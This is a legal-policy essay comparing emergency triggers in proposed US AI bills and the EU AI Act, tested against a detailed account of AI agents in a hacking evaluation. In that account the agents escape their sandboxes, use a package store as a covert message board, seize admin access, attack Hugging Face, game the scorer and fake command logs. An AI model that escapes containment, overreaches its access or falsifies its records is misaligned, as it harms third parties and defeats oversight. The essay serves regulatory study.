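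A broad victory could also hurt the industries the repeal is meant to help. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court blocked certain federal lawsuits against greenhouse-gas emitters because Congress had already given the EPA authority to regulate those emissions. Adler warns that if the Act does not cover greenhouse gases, emitters lose that protection, and states such as California might have more freedom to set their own vehicle limits.

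The EPA has already used the same reasoning elsewhere, before the courts have ruled on it. The agency relied on the rescission and on *Loper Bright* when it repealed most of its 2024 carbon limits for power plants, according to an undated Ritz Herald report, *EPA Finalizes Repeal of Most Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rules*.

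## 2024 to 2026: the triggers written into AI laws and bills

Unlike the Clean Air Act's section on car exhaust, two AI emergency bills from July 2026 list the specific events or harms that would justify an order, and they give numbers for some of them. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets the European Commission restrict a dangerous model. The Commission's powers took effect in August 2026.

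These texts differ most in what the government must establish before it can act. One bill requires an incident to have already happened, while the other bill and the European law let officials act on a risk.

### An incident that has occurred

Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown or a milder restriction, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

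The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
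- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves)

Only the item on deaths and damage requires actual harm. The government could therefore act before a disaster, despite the words "has occurred." Lieu and Moran treat a model hiding something from its monitors as enough of a warning to justify an order, even if nobody has been hurt. They have judged the risk in advance, so the Secretary only has to establish that a listed event happened. Regulators did much the same when they set fixed pollution levels for smog and soot emergencies.

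Such facts are easier to prove than forecasts. Two officials who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree, after reading the same server logs, that a model had disabled its monitoring software.

A list can miss dangers that have not yet produced an incident. Suppose a company's tests show that its new model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Nothing on the list has happened, so the Secretary could not stop the company from releasing the model.

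The list may also cover too much. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended, which might count as a loss-of-control scenario if the list is read literally. The main protection against an excessive order is that the required action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

### The exclusion of testing, and the looser test for companies

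An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. The exclusion has a good reason: testers try to make models deceive them or resist shutdown, and a company would have a reason to test less if each success exposed it to a shutdown order. But a company is also most likely to notice a danger early during testing, so the exclusion rules out some of the best advance evidence.

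The bill is unclear about systems that break out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. Its definition of red-teaming requires "a controlled environment", so the government could argue that the exclusion ends once the system escapes. A company could answer that the bill never defines "other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, which might exclude an unreleased model.

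Another part of the Kill Switch Act contains a looser test. The factors for the Secretary to consider when writing the rules on shutdown capability include a graduated framework that applies "when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident". Depending on how severe and immediate the risk is, a company might slow the system down, disable one capability, switch users to an earlier version or shut the system off.

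These rules would require a company to be able to take certain actions, but would not let the Secretary order it to take them. Lieu and Moran's bill would make companies prepare for a credible risk without giving the government power to act on one. Moving the "credible risk" wording into the emergency section would bring the bill close to an endangerment standard.

The reporting deadline is also awkward for an emergency law, because a company could wait 15 days after becoming aware of an incident before telling the Secretary. Once the Secretary issued an order, the company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the Secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill sets no special standard of review, so the judges would presumably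 apply the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

The order would have no expiry date, which is a particular problem when the trigger is a past event. It will always be true that the incident occurred, so the test would never require the Secretary to lift the order, even after the company had fixed the fault and the risk had passed.

### A risk that is present or impending

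Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. To use the emergency power in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce must find that a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because the bill covers development and internal use, a company could not argue that a model presents no danger simply because it is unreleased.

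The trigger is made of several definitions, one inside another:

1. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk".
2. A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that the company's work on the model, or use of it, will materially contribute to a large harm.
3. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, and it must come from a single incident.
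4. In that incident, the model must have done at least one of three things. It must have given help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

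The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form.

"Foreseeable" has roughly the same function as "may reasonably be anticipated" in the Clean Air Act. In the virus example, the Commerce Secretary could act on the test results before the company released the model, provided the results showed a foreseeable and material risk that was present or impending.

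"Material" is harder to interpret because the bill does not define it. The bill sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability, so "material" is the main word that could rule out far-fetched disasters. A court might let the required probability fall as the harm grows, as the D.C. Circuit did in the lead case, or it might require some minimum probability however large the harm. The second reading would limit the Secretary's power most in the cases that worry people most. The sponsors could settle the question by stating which reading they meant.

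The single-incident rule makes the trigger much narrower than the Clean Air Act's. In 1977 the House committee wanted the EPA to add up the effects of many small sources. But if a model helped 2,000 criminals steal $1 million each in unrelated frauds, no single incident would come near the threshold, even though the total loss would be $2 billion. Such harms arguably don't belong in an emergency power, because they build up slowly enough for ordinary regulation. But the FRONTIER Act's ordinary duties are mainly to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside assessments, and none lets the government halt a model over accumulated harm.

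The frontier-model definition limits the power too. It covers general models that a developer trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The official in charge of the thresholds may raise that number but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, those models will fall outside section 8 unless Congress amends the law.

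### The 72-hour referral

The bill also sets up a way for warnings to reach the Secretary. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would have access to the company's records, staff and systems.

If the verifier determined that a model's safeguards were inadequate "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary would then consider an emergency order but would not have to issue one.

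The Secretary's finding concerns only a model's risk, like an endangerment finding under the Clean Air Act, but the verifier also weighs the model's benefits. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A verifier could therefore conclude that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk but was useful enough for its safeguards to be adequate, and would then have no duty to refer the case.

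It would be safer to make verifiers report every imminent catastrophic risk and leave the Secretary to weigh any benefits. Verifiers would send more false alarms, but a referral does not stop anything by itself.

Smaller frontier developers would have no verifier. They would still have to report a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

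### Forty-five days before a court can review the order

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would normally have to give the company notice, a chance to respond and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip these steps if the risk was too imminent, but would have to explain why in writing. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it.

The company would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to show the company all the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. This is better than requiring the company to prove that its model is safe. But the bill does not define "adequate evidence", which may be a lower standard than the "more likely than not" that the benzene plurality required of OSHA. The Secretary, or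 a hearing officer the Secretary had chosen, would also preside over the hearing.

A provisional order would lapse after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever came first. If a company asked for a hearing on the first day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, the order would lapse around day 38 unless a final order had replaced it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, courts may not review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. Until then, the company could not ask a court to decide whether the order was arbitrary or lacked evidence. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the company would apparently never get a ruling on those questions. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan mentions court review but not this limit.

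A mistaken order could therefore keep a model off the market for more than six weeks without a court checking the evidence. A pesticide maker, by contrast, can challenge an emergency suspension in court at once. The bill has some protection against abuse. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts, and would have to send each order to four congressional committees within three days.

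A provisional order and the first 90-day final order could together last 135 days. The final order would need a written finding that gave its factual basis and main reasons, and the district court could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

The Secretary would also have to lift an order, in whole or in part, once the restricted activity no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The company could apply for this at any time and get an answer within 14 days. Unlike an order under the Kill Switch Act, an order under section 8 would therefore depend on the danger continuing.

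Under the bill, if the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the department must apply them to the model before the Secretary can make the finding. But section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who never does can skip the assessment. Congress could fix this weakness by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

### Emergency action without an emergency law

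In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted without any such statute when it placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Anthropic said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards so that the model would find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them.

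The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The export rule worked as a general shutdown because the government was using a law written for a different purpose. The department lifted the controls later that month.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would prevent some of this. Any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk only under that section. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the company could sue. However, an official could probably avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as a threat to national security that fell short of a catastrophe. The provision would work best if courts examined a restriction's real purpose as well as its stated one.

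### The European Union's route through evaluation

Articles 90 to 93 of the EU's AI Act apply to general-purpose AI models and focus mainly on the most capable ones, which may carry a "systemic risk". The Act defines this risk to include "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is broader than the FRONTIER Act's list of weapons, crimes and escapes, and it has no minimum number of deaths.

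A scientific panel of independent experts can start the process under Article 90 by sending a reasoned alert to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the company that provides the model. If the AI Office needs to investigate further, it can test the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary.

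Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the company reduce the risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It can also request that the company restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Refusing a request can lead to a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated concern" only for the milder remedy, mitigation measures. It lists the power to restrict or recall a model separately, and the only stated condition is that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for a mitigation measure, since EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. But anyone copying Article 93 should explicitly apply the "serious and substantiated concern" test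 to restrictions and recalls too.

Under the European process, officials can examine a model before they restrict it, so they have much better evidence than they would for a provisional order signed over a weekend. The process is slower, and these four articles contain no separate fast track with its own deadlines. The remedy applies to models on the market, so unlike Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, it would not clearly reach a model that a company used only internally.

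### The triggers compared

The table lists the triggers in order, from the one that requires a past event to those that require only a forecast. For comparison, the last row gives the Clean Air Act's test for vehicle emissions.

| Law or bill | What the government must establish | Who decides | Remedy | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency order | A listed incident "has occurred" outside testing; one of the four kinds requires 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Secretary of Homeland Security | Shutdown or a milder restriction | No limit | Reconsideration by the Secretary; D.C. Circuit |
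| FRONTIER Act, final order | A "present or impending" risk of a catastrophe, in a written finding | Secretary of Commerce | Suspension or restriction of development, deployment or internal use | 90 days, renewable | District court in Washington, then D.C. Circuit |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | The same risk, on a preliminary determination | Secretary of Commerce | The same | Up to 45 days | Hearing in the department; before a final order, courts hear only constitutional claims |
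| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, for mitigation; "necessary and appropriate", for a restriction or recall | European Commission | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | No limit | EU courts |
| AI Kill Switch Act, capability rules | Evidence of a "credible risk" of a listed incident | Secretary of Homeland Security, when writing the rules | The company must be able to respond; the rules give no power to order a halt | Until the rules change | Ordinary review of rules |
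| Clean Air Act, section 202(a) | Pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare, and a contribution from vehicles | EPA Administrator | Emission standards | Until repealed | D.C. Circuit |

The ranking is rough because the tests differ in more than one way. The European test does not require imminent harm, so the Commission can act on a more distant danger than the Commerce Secretary could. But the Commission needs a substantiated concern before it can request mitigation, and that concern may take more evidence than a preliminary determination.

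None of the AI provisions in the table uses the word "endanger" as its test, but section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is in substance an endangerment standard, because it lets the government act when it judges that there is a risk. The European provisions come close to being one. The Kill Switch Act's emergency power does not come close, because the Secretary cannot act on a forecast, even though most of the incidents the Act lists are warning signs that do no harm themselves.

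The AI bills also lack the slower half of the environmental model, in which the EPA can find a moderate danger under the Clean Air Act and must then write standards to control it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a finding requires the risk of a catastrophe and leads only to a temporary halt. The Commerce Department would write rules for companies' safety plans within 180 days, whether or not it had found any danger. A finding that a model was dangerous but not catastrophic would not lead to stricter standards. No scholar or legislator appears to have made a prominent proposal to fill this gap by putting the Clean Air Act's wording into an AI law.

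Other lawmakers want to act without a finding of danger. WLRN reported that Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar planned a bill to permanently ban "superintelligence AI", which they defined partly as systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Congress would judge the danger itself, as it did in 1990 when it listed 189 hazardous air pollutants in the Clean Air Act, so no agency could cause delay by refusing to make a finding. But Congress could identify those pollutants by name, while officials would have to decide which AI systems met the definition of superintelligence, and that decision could be as contentious as a finding of danger.

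### After the November elections

Congress had passed neither emergency bill by the end of November 2026. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, wanted a committee to amend the bill and vote on it in September. He also wanted to add language on containing models. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action since the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced.

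Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, which they take over in January 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for laws on frontier-model safety, but considers the scope and timing uncertain because a Republican remains in the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). In September President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so they would need many Republican votes.

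House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November. He wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new members take their seats, but Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Moran, his Republican co-sponsor, is one of three chairs of a new House AI safety caucus, which plans to help write AI bills and to assess the causes of AI incidents for Congress.

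On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes.

Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The changes reported by then did not concern the emergency trigger, but the definitions and court provisions in section 8 could still change. Any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

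## Acting earlier: a worked AI case and the cost of false alarms

An AI clause modelled on the Clean Air Act's 1977 phrase could read:

> The Secretary may restrict the training, testing, use or release of a frontier model that, in the Secretary's judgment, causes or contributes to AI activity which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger life, health or property before ordinary regulation could prevent the harm.

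"AI activity" replaces "air pollution", so the Secretary could consider several companies' models together. The clause sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. Its closing words limit it to dangers that ordinary rules would be too slow to prevent.

This test is looser than the one for emergency powers in either of the July 2026 bills. That is worth having only if it would let the government act sooner in a real case. The attack on Hugging Face that month is a good case to try because it is well documented.

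### What OpenAI knew, and when

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies. The agents that broke into it were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string, or flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents worked in sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal store.

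The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026:

- **12 May.** During a training run, an agent left a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board.
- **26 May.** Agents used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access.
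- **27 June.** A security alarm went off because agents were scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5 July.** The store had crashed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter limits and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
- **8 July.** Agents got back onto the internet through the rebuilt store and started a new message board.
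- **11 July.** Agents extracted secret credentials from a Hugging Face server and later ran their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to administrator access across several clusters of machines.
- **20 July.** OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and agreed with them on seven questions, which left out the company's own investigation and the effectiveness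 of its safeguards. The account of what staff knew before the attack therefore comes from the company itself, though it is more believable because it is unflattering. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised it as a failure to act on several warnings.

The motive was almost impossible to predict. Many of the tasks had no solution, and the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not running such a check. Under an endangerment standard, an official needs to foresee only that agents with these skills and habits might harm somebody, not their motive for doing so.

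### When each test would have allowed an order

Suppose both bills and the model clause had been law in May 2026, and that the models were large enough to be covered. The table applies each test to what OpenAI staff knew on five dates.

| Date | What staff knew | Model clause | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Weak case | Arguable on a literal reading | No |
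| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were scanning the internal network | Arguable | Doubtful, because of the exclusion for testing | Weak case |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the package store | Yes | Doubtful, for the same reason | Arguable |
| 11 July | Nothing about the attack | Yes, had anyone known | Yes, had anyone known, if the attack was not "testing" | Probably, had anyone known |
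| 20 July | OpenAI's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Arguable, but weaker as OpenAI shut the models down |

By 5 July, six days before the breach, a reasonable official could have expected harm to somebody's property. The agents had taken over a system that was supposed to help confine them, their safeguards were off, and OpenAI was about to restart the same kind of test. The evidence from 27 June was weaker, since scanning a network is fairly normal for an agent in a hacking test.

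The FRONTIER Act requires much more. On 5 July the agents were already evading their developer's control, which is conduct the Act lists, but there was little evidence of a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of a loss above $1 billion. The case would have been stronger on 12 July, because anyone with administrator access to Hugging Face's machines might have been able to tamper with files that many other companies download, and the Act counts damage to intangible property. The risk shrank quickly after 20 July, when OpenAI blocked the test. OpenAI reported the models shut down by 23 July, though it found another version still running on 29 July.

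The Kill Switch Act is also complicated to apply here because it covers companies that offer their technology to others, and about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and one of those agents also ran code on a Hugging Face server. The government could have acted on Sol alone. It could also have argued that a company covered because of one product has to answer for its other large systems, since the definition of "covered technology" itself requires only a certain cost of computing power.

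### Was the attack "structured testing"?

OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the attack did not meet the Kill Switch Act's requirement of happening "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents were working on test tasks throughout, and OpenAI (2026) first announced the attack as a "security incident during model evaluation".

"Outside" can refer to time or to place. If it refers to time, everything the agents did between the start and end of their runs was testing, including the break-in. If it refers to place, the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left the test environment. They had left by 9 July at the latest, when agents took over a sandbox that a stranger was renting from the cloud company Modal.

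The second reading is better. The exclusion protects companies that provoke bad behaviour to study it, and nobody was studying Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. The instructions also told agents to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI's own later statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But the bill's text does not settle the question, and a judge might have taken months to decide it.

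The exclusion also means that the Act, read literally, might have allowed an order over fairly minor events in May but left the power to issue one in doubt after a serious attack. The agent that left the first note was in training, which is arguably not testing. On 26 May, agents in what OpenAI calls an unrelated research workload used other people's exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face's site. Congress could fix this mismatch by ending the exclusion as soon as a system gains access to anything outside the approved test environment.

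### How the Secretary would have found out

None of these tests helps if the official doesn't know about the incident. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion by 13 July, when it cut off the agents' access, but the attack was almost over by then. Any earlier warning would have had to come from OpenAI, so the reporting deadlines matter as much as the triggers.

The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report. The report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the breach, if the count started on 27 June, or on 20 July if it started on 5 July. Under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule, a report on the events of 5 July would have been due on 8 July, more than two days before the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. That is just enough time for a provisional order.

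The 72-hour rule applies to "loss of control" of a model, a term the FRONTIER Act does not define. Staff had decided on 27 June to let the test continue, and they restarted testing two days after finding the compromise, so they might not have thought they had lost control of the model. A duty to report specific events, such as an agent gaining administrator access without permission, would be harder to overlook.

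Even a perfect reporting rule could not have led to a federal order during the attack. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the company could have stopped the runs in time, but a government department starting from that alert probably could not have.

### Lead evidence and AI evidence

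In the leaded-petrol case, the D.C. Circuit let the EPA act on many imperfect studies that supported the same conclusion. AI officials are beginning to have similar evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. No single incident proves that a disaster is coming, but together they make another escape easier to anticipate. However, a list of incidents leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong, so officials cannot use it to determine how common the problem is.

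The EPA could also estimate how much each microgram of lead in the air added to a child's blood. OpenAI has found something that looks a little like a dose. The more reasoning it allowed an agent to do, the more likely the agent was to use the message board. Impossible tasks also mattered. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. These figures connect working conditions with misbehaviour, but they don't measure how much harm a given amount of misbehaviour causes, which is what an endangerment finding is about.

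Lead acted through a known mechanism in the body, the disruption of haem production. OpenAI offers a plausible mechanism for its agents too. Some cheated during training, were rewarded for it, and so learned to cheat more. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as training went on. This fits what happened later, but it is OpenAI's own analysis, made after the event. The METR team could not run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

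The EPA spent nearly three years on its leaded-petrol rule, while the agents took over much of Hugging Face's system in less than a day. But investigators can also collect evidence about AI very quickly, because computers log so much of what a model does. In six days at OpenAI's offices, the METR team worked through more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They had to rely on AI agents to read most of it, and they warn that those agents made mistakes and could have misled them.

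The comparison with lead fails most clearly on testing. Measuring a child's blood lead does not change it, but the ExploitGym agents thought hard about how OpenAI would score them and tried to falsify the record. Wijk and colleagues at METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which an agent had faked the record of a command. All the examples they found were small trials, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two statements concern different runs.

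Tests can exaggerate a danger too. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also warned that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use. An official may therefore not know whether the real danger is larger or smaller than a test result suggests.

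The legal reasoning from the lead case applies to AI better than the science does. An AI regulator could lawfully combine many imperfect pieces of evidence, but it would have much less basis for estimating how large the danger was.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

The figures below are illustrative. The rule for choosing between a false alarm and a missed emergency is to halt when the probability of disaster exceeds *C* / (*C* + *H*), where *C* is the loss from a mistaken halt and *H* is the harm a justified halt prevents.

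If a mistaken halt costs $1 billion and a justified one averts $100 billion of harm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If the halt would work only half the time, the expected benefit falls to $50 billion and the threshold rises to about 2 per cent. For a $1 billion disaster, the minimum for a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act, even a fully effective halt would need a probability above 50 per cent. Because the threshold depends so heavily on *H*, the size of the harm, an official should have to state and defend her estimate of it.

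Real emergencies are rare, which creates a second problem even with a threshold as low as 1 per cent. Suppose there are 10,000 worrying cases, and 100 of them are real emergencies. The government's test catches 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

| | Real emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order issued | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No order | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
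| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 orders, 495 (about 85 per cent) are mistaken. The test is fairly accurate, but harmless cases so outnumber dangerous ones that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct orders.

The orders can still be worthwhile. About 15 per cent of them are justified, well above the 1 per cent threshold. If each mistake costs $1 billion and each disaster averted saves $100 billion, the 585 orders cost $495 billion and save $9 trillion. They are worth their cost as long as a disaster is more than 5.5 times as expensive as a mistaken halt. If each disaster cost only $1 billion, the same orders would cost $495 billion and save $90 billion.

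False alarms also do harm that the monetary figures leave out. An official whose orders are mistaken 85 per cent of the time will lose the trust of judges and the public, and companies will have more reason to hide their problems from her. If a second test with the same error rates examined every flagged case, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, only about 23 per cent of the remaining orders would be mistaken, but the government would miss 19 real emergencies instead of 10. Independence is a large assumption for AI, because a model that produces a wrong result on one test may do so on the next for the same reason.

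Nobody outside OpenAI can fill in this table for the alarm of 27 June, because OpenAI has not said how many similar alarms turned out to be harmless. If there were hundreds, the decision to let the test run was more reasonable than it looks now.

### The risks of precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), argues that a strong precautionary principle defeats itself. Precautions carry their own risks, so a rule against taking risks would forbid both the activity and the precaution. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice vivid dangers and overlook the less obvious dangers of guarding against them. MTBE, the petrol additive that helped to replace lead and then polluted groundwater, is a good example of a precaution with its own risks.

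The criticism applies to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI runs tests such as ExploitGym to find out what its models can do and what safeguards they need. If the government had stopped such testing altogether, OpenAI might have released more dangerous models without knowing it. An order against a released model could also cut off people who use it to defend their computers.

In the same book, Sunstein defends a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks. His argument against the broader principle is a reason to make the Secretary compare the dangers of an order with the dangers of doing nothing, as the EPA must when it suspends a pesticide. The model clause does not require this comparison, so Congress would need to add it when setting out the remedies.

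Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a more practical case against the Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law in time to stop a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to aim only for the legal minimum, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety". American rules would not bind Chinese developers, who might gain an advantage. And a government that can switch off a communications technology could abuse that power to restrict speech. Opponents of a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" had similar fears, according to Reason.

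Thierer is right about speed once an attack is under way, but his argument is weaker for the weeks beforehand, when there were several chances to act. His point about a false baseline is plausible, but his example, slow American approval of commercial drones, concerns permission to operate rather than emergency orders. His point about foreign competition also applies less to emergency orders, because a short order against one dangerous model would hurt American companies far less than a licensing system would.

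He also said that, by most accounts, the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". He said this in July, before the detailed reports came out. Those reports show that the instructions limited agents to one specified flaw, and that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

The danger of abuse is his strongest point, and the model clause is more open to abuse than either bill because "may reasonably be anticipated" leaves so much to one official's judgment. But the danger exists even without a new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls written for another purpose to take two Anthropic models offline.

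### Smaller orders and the cost of waiting

Much of the disagreement about evidence arises because people imagine only one remedy, a total shutdown. The break-even formula gives very different answers for smaller remedies. The costs below are again illustrative, and each order is assumed to prevent $1 billion of harm if the danger is real.

| Order | Cost if mistaken | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
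| Hand over the logs and answer questions | $1 million | 0.1 per cent |
| Pause one test for a few days | $10 million | 1 per cent |
| Suspend one internal research model | $100 million | 9 per cent |
| Take a commercial model off the market | $1 billion | 50 per cent |

On this scale, the signs of late May would have justified questions, and the discovery of 5 July would have justified keeping ExploitGym switched off until somebody independent had checked the rebuilt package store. Neither would have justified shutting down ChatGPT. The FRONTIER Act already allows narrow orders. The Secretary could restrict a model for particular uses, or only until certain safeguards were in place, and would have to describe any corrective action that could end the danger. For the largest developers, the Commerce Department could also demand an extra assessment after a serious incident. But the Act requires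 the same finding of imminent catastrophic risk for its mildest emergency order as for its harshest. It would work better if it required stronger evidence for harsher orders.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule like this for itself. If its monitors raise a severe alarm and staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is stricter than anything in the two bills. The company can accept this because pausing one experiment disrupts little.

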